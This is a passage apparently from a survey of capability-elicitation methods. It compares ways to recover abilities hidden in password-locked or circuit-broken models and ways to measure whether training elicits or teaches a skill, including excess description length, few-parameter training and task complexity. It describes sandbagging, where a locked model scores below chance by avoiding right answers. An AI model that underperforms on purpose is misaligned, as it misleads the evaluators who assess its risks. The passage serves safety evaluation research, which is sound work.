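*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning (further training) and steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs). The researchers tested password-locked models and a tougher kind built with circuit-breaking, which diverts the internal activity a model would need for the task. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the tougher models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

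Later work has partly reversed the result on steering. The steering that failed adds a fixed amount to some component of the model's activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) instead sets the component to the value it has when the model answers properly. On multiple-choice questions, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores in eleven password-locked models. (Above 100%, the model did slightly better than with its password.) In one small model, the component was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the component reached roughly 31, so adding too little had little effect. The method still failed on circuit-broken models.

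Testers can't apply the human test to steering, because nobody can set a person's brain activity to a chosen value. But when steering works, it is good evidence of latent ability, because it sets the same few values for every question and so can't supply the answer to any one of them. Le and colleagues also worked out the settings from school science questions and used them to recover hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects, which school science doesn't teach.

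They needed a record of the model's activity when it was answering properly, which a tester who doesn't know the password may not have. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes a method that uses correct answers instead. With 40 correct answers, it raised the average accuracy of six locked models on school science from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and the unlocked models scored 92%. Forty answers to four-option questions hold at most 80 bits of information, far too little to teach anyone school science. Guessing would give about 25%, so a model that scores 5% is probably using its knowledge to avoid the right answers.

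All these models are artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model may follow a simple rule about the password, whereas real hidden abilities could depend on context in much more complicated ways. They also trained the model to answer well when given the password, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Success on a locked model shows that a method can recover hidden ability, but it doesn't show whether a gain on an ordinary model came from unlocking or teaching.

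### Counting what a model absorbs in training

For ordinary models, a tester can use excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues propose as a measure of how much a model absorbs in training. It requires training questions with correct labels and a separate set of test questions. The calculation has four steps.

1. Give the model a training question and record the probability it assigns to the correct label. Convert this into a cost in bits, $-\log_2 p$. A label with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and one with 25% costs 2.
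2. Train the model on that label, then move on to the next question. Add up the costs.
3. When training is complete, which may take several more passes through the same data, measure the model's average cost per label on the test questions.
4. Multiply that average by the number of training labels and subtract the result from the total in step 2.

With $\ell_i$ for the cost of training label $i$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the average cost on the test, the excess description length of $n$ labels is:

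$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Donoway and colleagues explain excess description length with a story about two people. Alice has the questions and the labels, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same untrained model. Alice sends Bob the labels one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, so a label to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. After each label, both train their copies in the same way. Bob ends up with the trained model although Alice never sent him its parameters. Some of the bits she sent are now part of the model, in the sense that it can predict new labels better, and excess description length counts these bits. The rest reflect what the model still can't predict.

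Suppose two models each train on four labels and finish with a test cost of 0.1 bits per label.

| | Cost of each label in turn | Total | Final model's cost for four labels | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow run** | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 bits |
| **Fast run** | 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 bits |

Both models give the correct label a probability of 50% before training and about 93% after, so their scores at those two points look the same. In the fast run, the model learned everything from the first label, much as a perfect sorter of film reviews needs only one example to learn whether "A" means favourable. In the slow run, the second label still added 0.5 bits and the third 0.2 bits.

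A difference of 0.7 bits over four labels could easily be chance. To separate eliciting from teaching, Donoway and colleagues look at how much information the model absorbs per example as the training set grows. If the model already has the ability, the first few examples show it what to do and later ones add little, so the amount per example falls steadily. If the model has to learn something new, the amount may rise before it falls.

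One of their simplified models shows why. In it, a task consists of 100 unrelated facts, each example teaches one fact at random, and knowing a fact saves 1 bit on any question about it. By their formula, an AI model absorbs about 0.05 bits per example from 10 examples, 0.30 from 180 and 0.10 from 1,000. After 10 examples, it doesn't know the fact behind about 90% of new questions, so what it learned rarely helps on the test. By 1,000 examples, it has seen nearly every fact, and most examples are repeats.

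The researchers report that real models show both patterns. In their most convincing experiment, they taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before measuring how it learned a task that depends on that skill. The pattern changed from teaching to eliciting, and the model needed 10 to 100 times less information. When they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn, the measure fell to almost zero. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of models, also found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level of performance. In many cases, one example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

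The result can still mislead. A model may quickly learn to begin its replies with "The answer is", and the resulting drop in loss can look like unlocking even if the model is no better at the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the loss on the words that carry the answer. Training settings also matter, because a model that learns in smaller steps has a higher loss on the early labels, which can make a latent ability look newly taught.

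The measure also covers only supervised training, in which the model learns from correct labels. It doesn't apply to a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", which contains no labels, so a tester has no per-label values to add up.

### Training only a few parameters

Another approach is to restrict how much a model can store during training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model's performance and that of a fully trained one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

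At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. That leaves very little room for a new skill, so a large gain suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. The number of parameters is an upper limit on how many are needed, because choosing them better than at random might require fewer.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the word problems in GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters. These take up 26 bytes, the same as the text "show work before answering". The result required reinforcement learning, as supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. They argue that supervised training pushes the model to store every detail of the written solutions, useful or not, whereas reinforcement learning only marks the model's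 own attempts right or wrong.

The limit applies to what the model stores, not to the feedback it receives. Training on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, could supply as many as 90,000 marks. The training process can use a lot of feedback to pick out one short instruction, just as the tester does by keeping the best of 1,024 prompts.

The size of the gain also depends on the default way of asking the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same untrained model scored 88.2%. Measured from that score, training 13 parameters adds only about 3 points, so most of the 15-point rise may reflect a poor default.

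### Measures that can include prompts

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts prompts, training data and changed parameters on one scale. It defines the complexity of a task as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The information a model contains about the task is how much shorter that program can be when it has access to the model. Any prompt or training data counts towards the program's length.

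For example, the prompt "Let's think step by step" is 24 characters long, or 192 bits as plain text. In Kojima and colleagues' experiment, adding it raised the score on the MultiArith word problems by 61 points. No known program close to that length can solve written word problems without a model, so nearly all the necessary information must already have been in the model.

A short prompt does not by itself show that the model already had the ability. One line of Python can solve the last-letter puzzles without a model, so a short prompt that states the rule could contain everything a solver lacks. Even a short answer key would not count as a solution, because the program has to work on new questions.

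Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image, could adapt models to perform strongly on some tasks. Models with only the first stage of training, on general text, sometimes needed gigabytes of added material to perform strongly. That much material could teach a great deal, so in those cases strong performance is weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

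The measure has two limitations. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, so researchers can only report the shortest one they have found. They also leave standard Python libraries out of the length, so a scaffold with a calculator would add almost nothing to it, even if the calculator did all the arithmetic.

For hints that differ from question to question, a tester can estimate usable information, which Xu and colleagues define relative to a particular solver. The tester trains two predictors of the same type on many questions, one with the hints and one with an uninformative placeholder, and compares their average log loss on new questions. If the hints cut the loss from 1.5 bits to 0.6, they give that type of solver 0.9 bits of usable information per question. Xu and colleagues show that the error in the estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of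 examples, so four times as much data halves it.

The tester can choose the solver, so hints that people can't read still count if a model can use them. Frey and Ethayarajh also describe a version for single questions, in which a hint that raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 50% is worth 1 bit, and one that lowers it from 50% to 25% is worth −1 bit. A tester can use these figures to find a hint that gives away one particular answer.

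The method doesn't work for a hint that is the same for every question. Suppose the hint is "A means favourable" and the questions are film reviews. Both predictors would learn the convention from their training labels, so the estimate would be 0 bits, although the hint gives one bit to a solver who doesn't know the convention. To count that bit, the tester would need many versions of the test with the letters swapped at random.

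If a tester skips the training and compares the model's own predictions with and without the prompt, the comparison only restates the model's gain in bits and doesn't show where the gain came from. "Let's think step by step", for example, would appear to provide information because it makes right answers more probable.

### Cost, access and what each method can decide

| Method | Main cost | Access needed | What it can decide |
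|---|---|---|---|
| **Human test** | Two groups of people for each intervention | Permission to prompt the model | Whether people gain |
| **Password-locked models** | Training a model to hide an ability | The parameters of any suitable model | Whether a method can recover hidden ability |
| **Excess description length** | Training runs of several sizes | Training, and the probabilities of labels | Whether training mostly elicited or taught |
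| **Few-parameter training** | Many small training runs | The model's parameters | How little a model has to store to improve |
| **Task complexity** | A search for short programs | Prompting, or the parameters if the program trains the model | An upper limit on the information a model needs |
| **Usable information** | Many labelled questions with varied hints | Predictors that the tester can train | How much the hints help a chosen type of solver |

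The choice of method often depends on the evaluator's access to the model. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't change its parameters and may not see its probabilities, but can still run the human test, use control prompts, and count an expert's help in bits. A developer can use every method in the table, and may find it cheaper to train a model on a few dozen examples than to recruit 500 people with the right skills.

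Training can also help interpret a prompt that none of the training measures covers directly. Suppose a model's score on a set of security tasks rises from 20% to 60% when the prompt includes a ten-page guide. People would probably do better with the guide too, so the human test would classify it as information. A developer could remove the guide and train the model on solutions to five tasks that involve different software and kinds of flaw. If the score again reaches 60%, the model could probably do the tasks already. The guide might still have contained information the model lacked, but the model didn't need that information to reach 60%. If the model needs thousands of solutions, it probably lacked much of what the guide contains. If even thousands don't help, the result is inconclusive, because training sometimes fails to recover an ability researchers know the model has.
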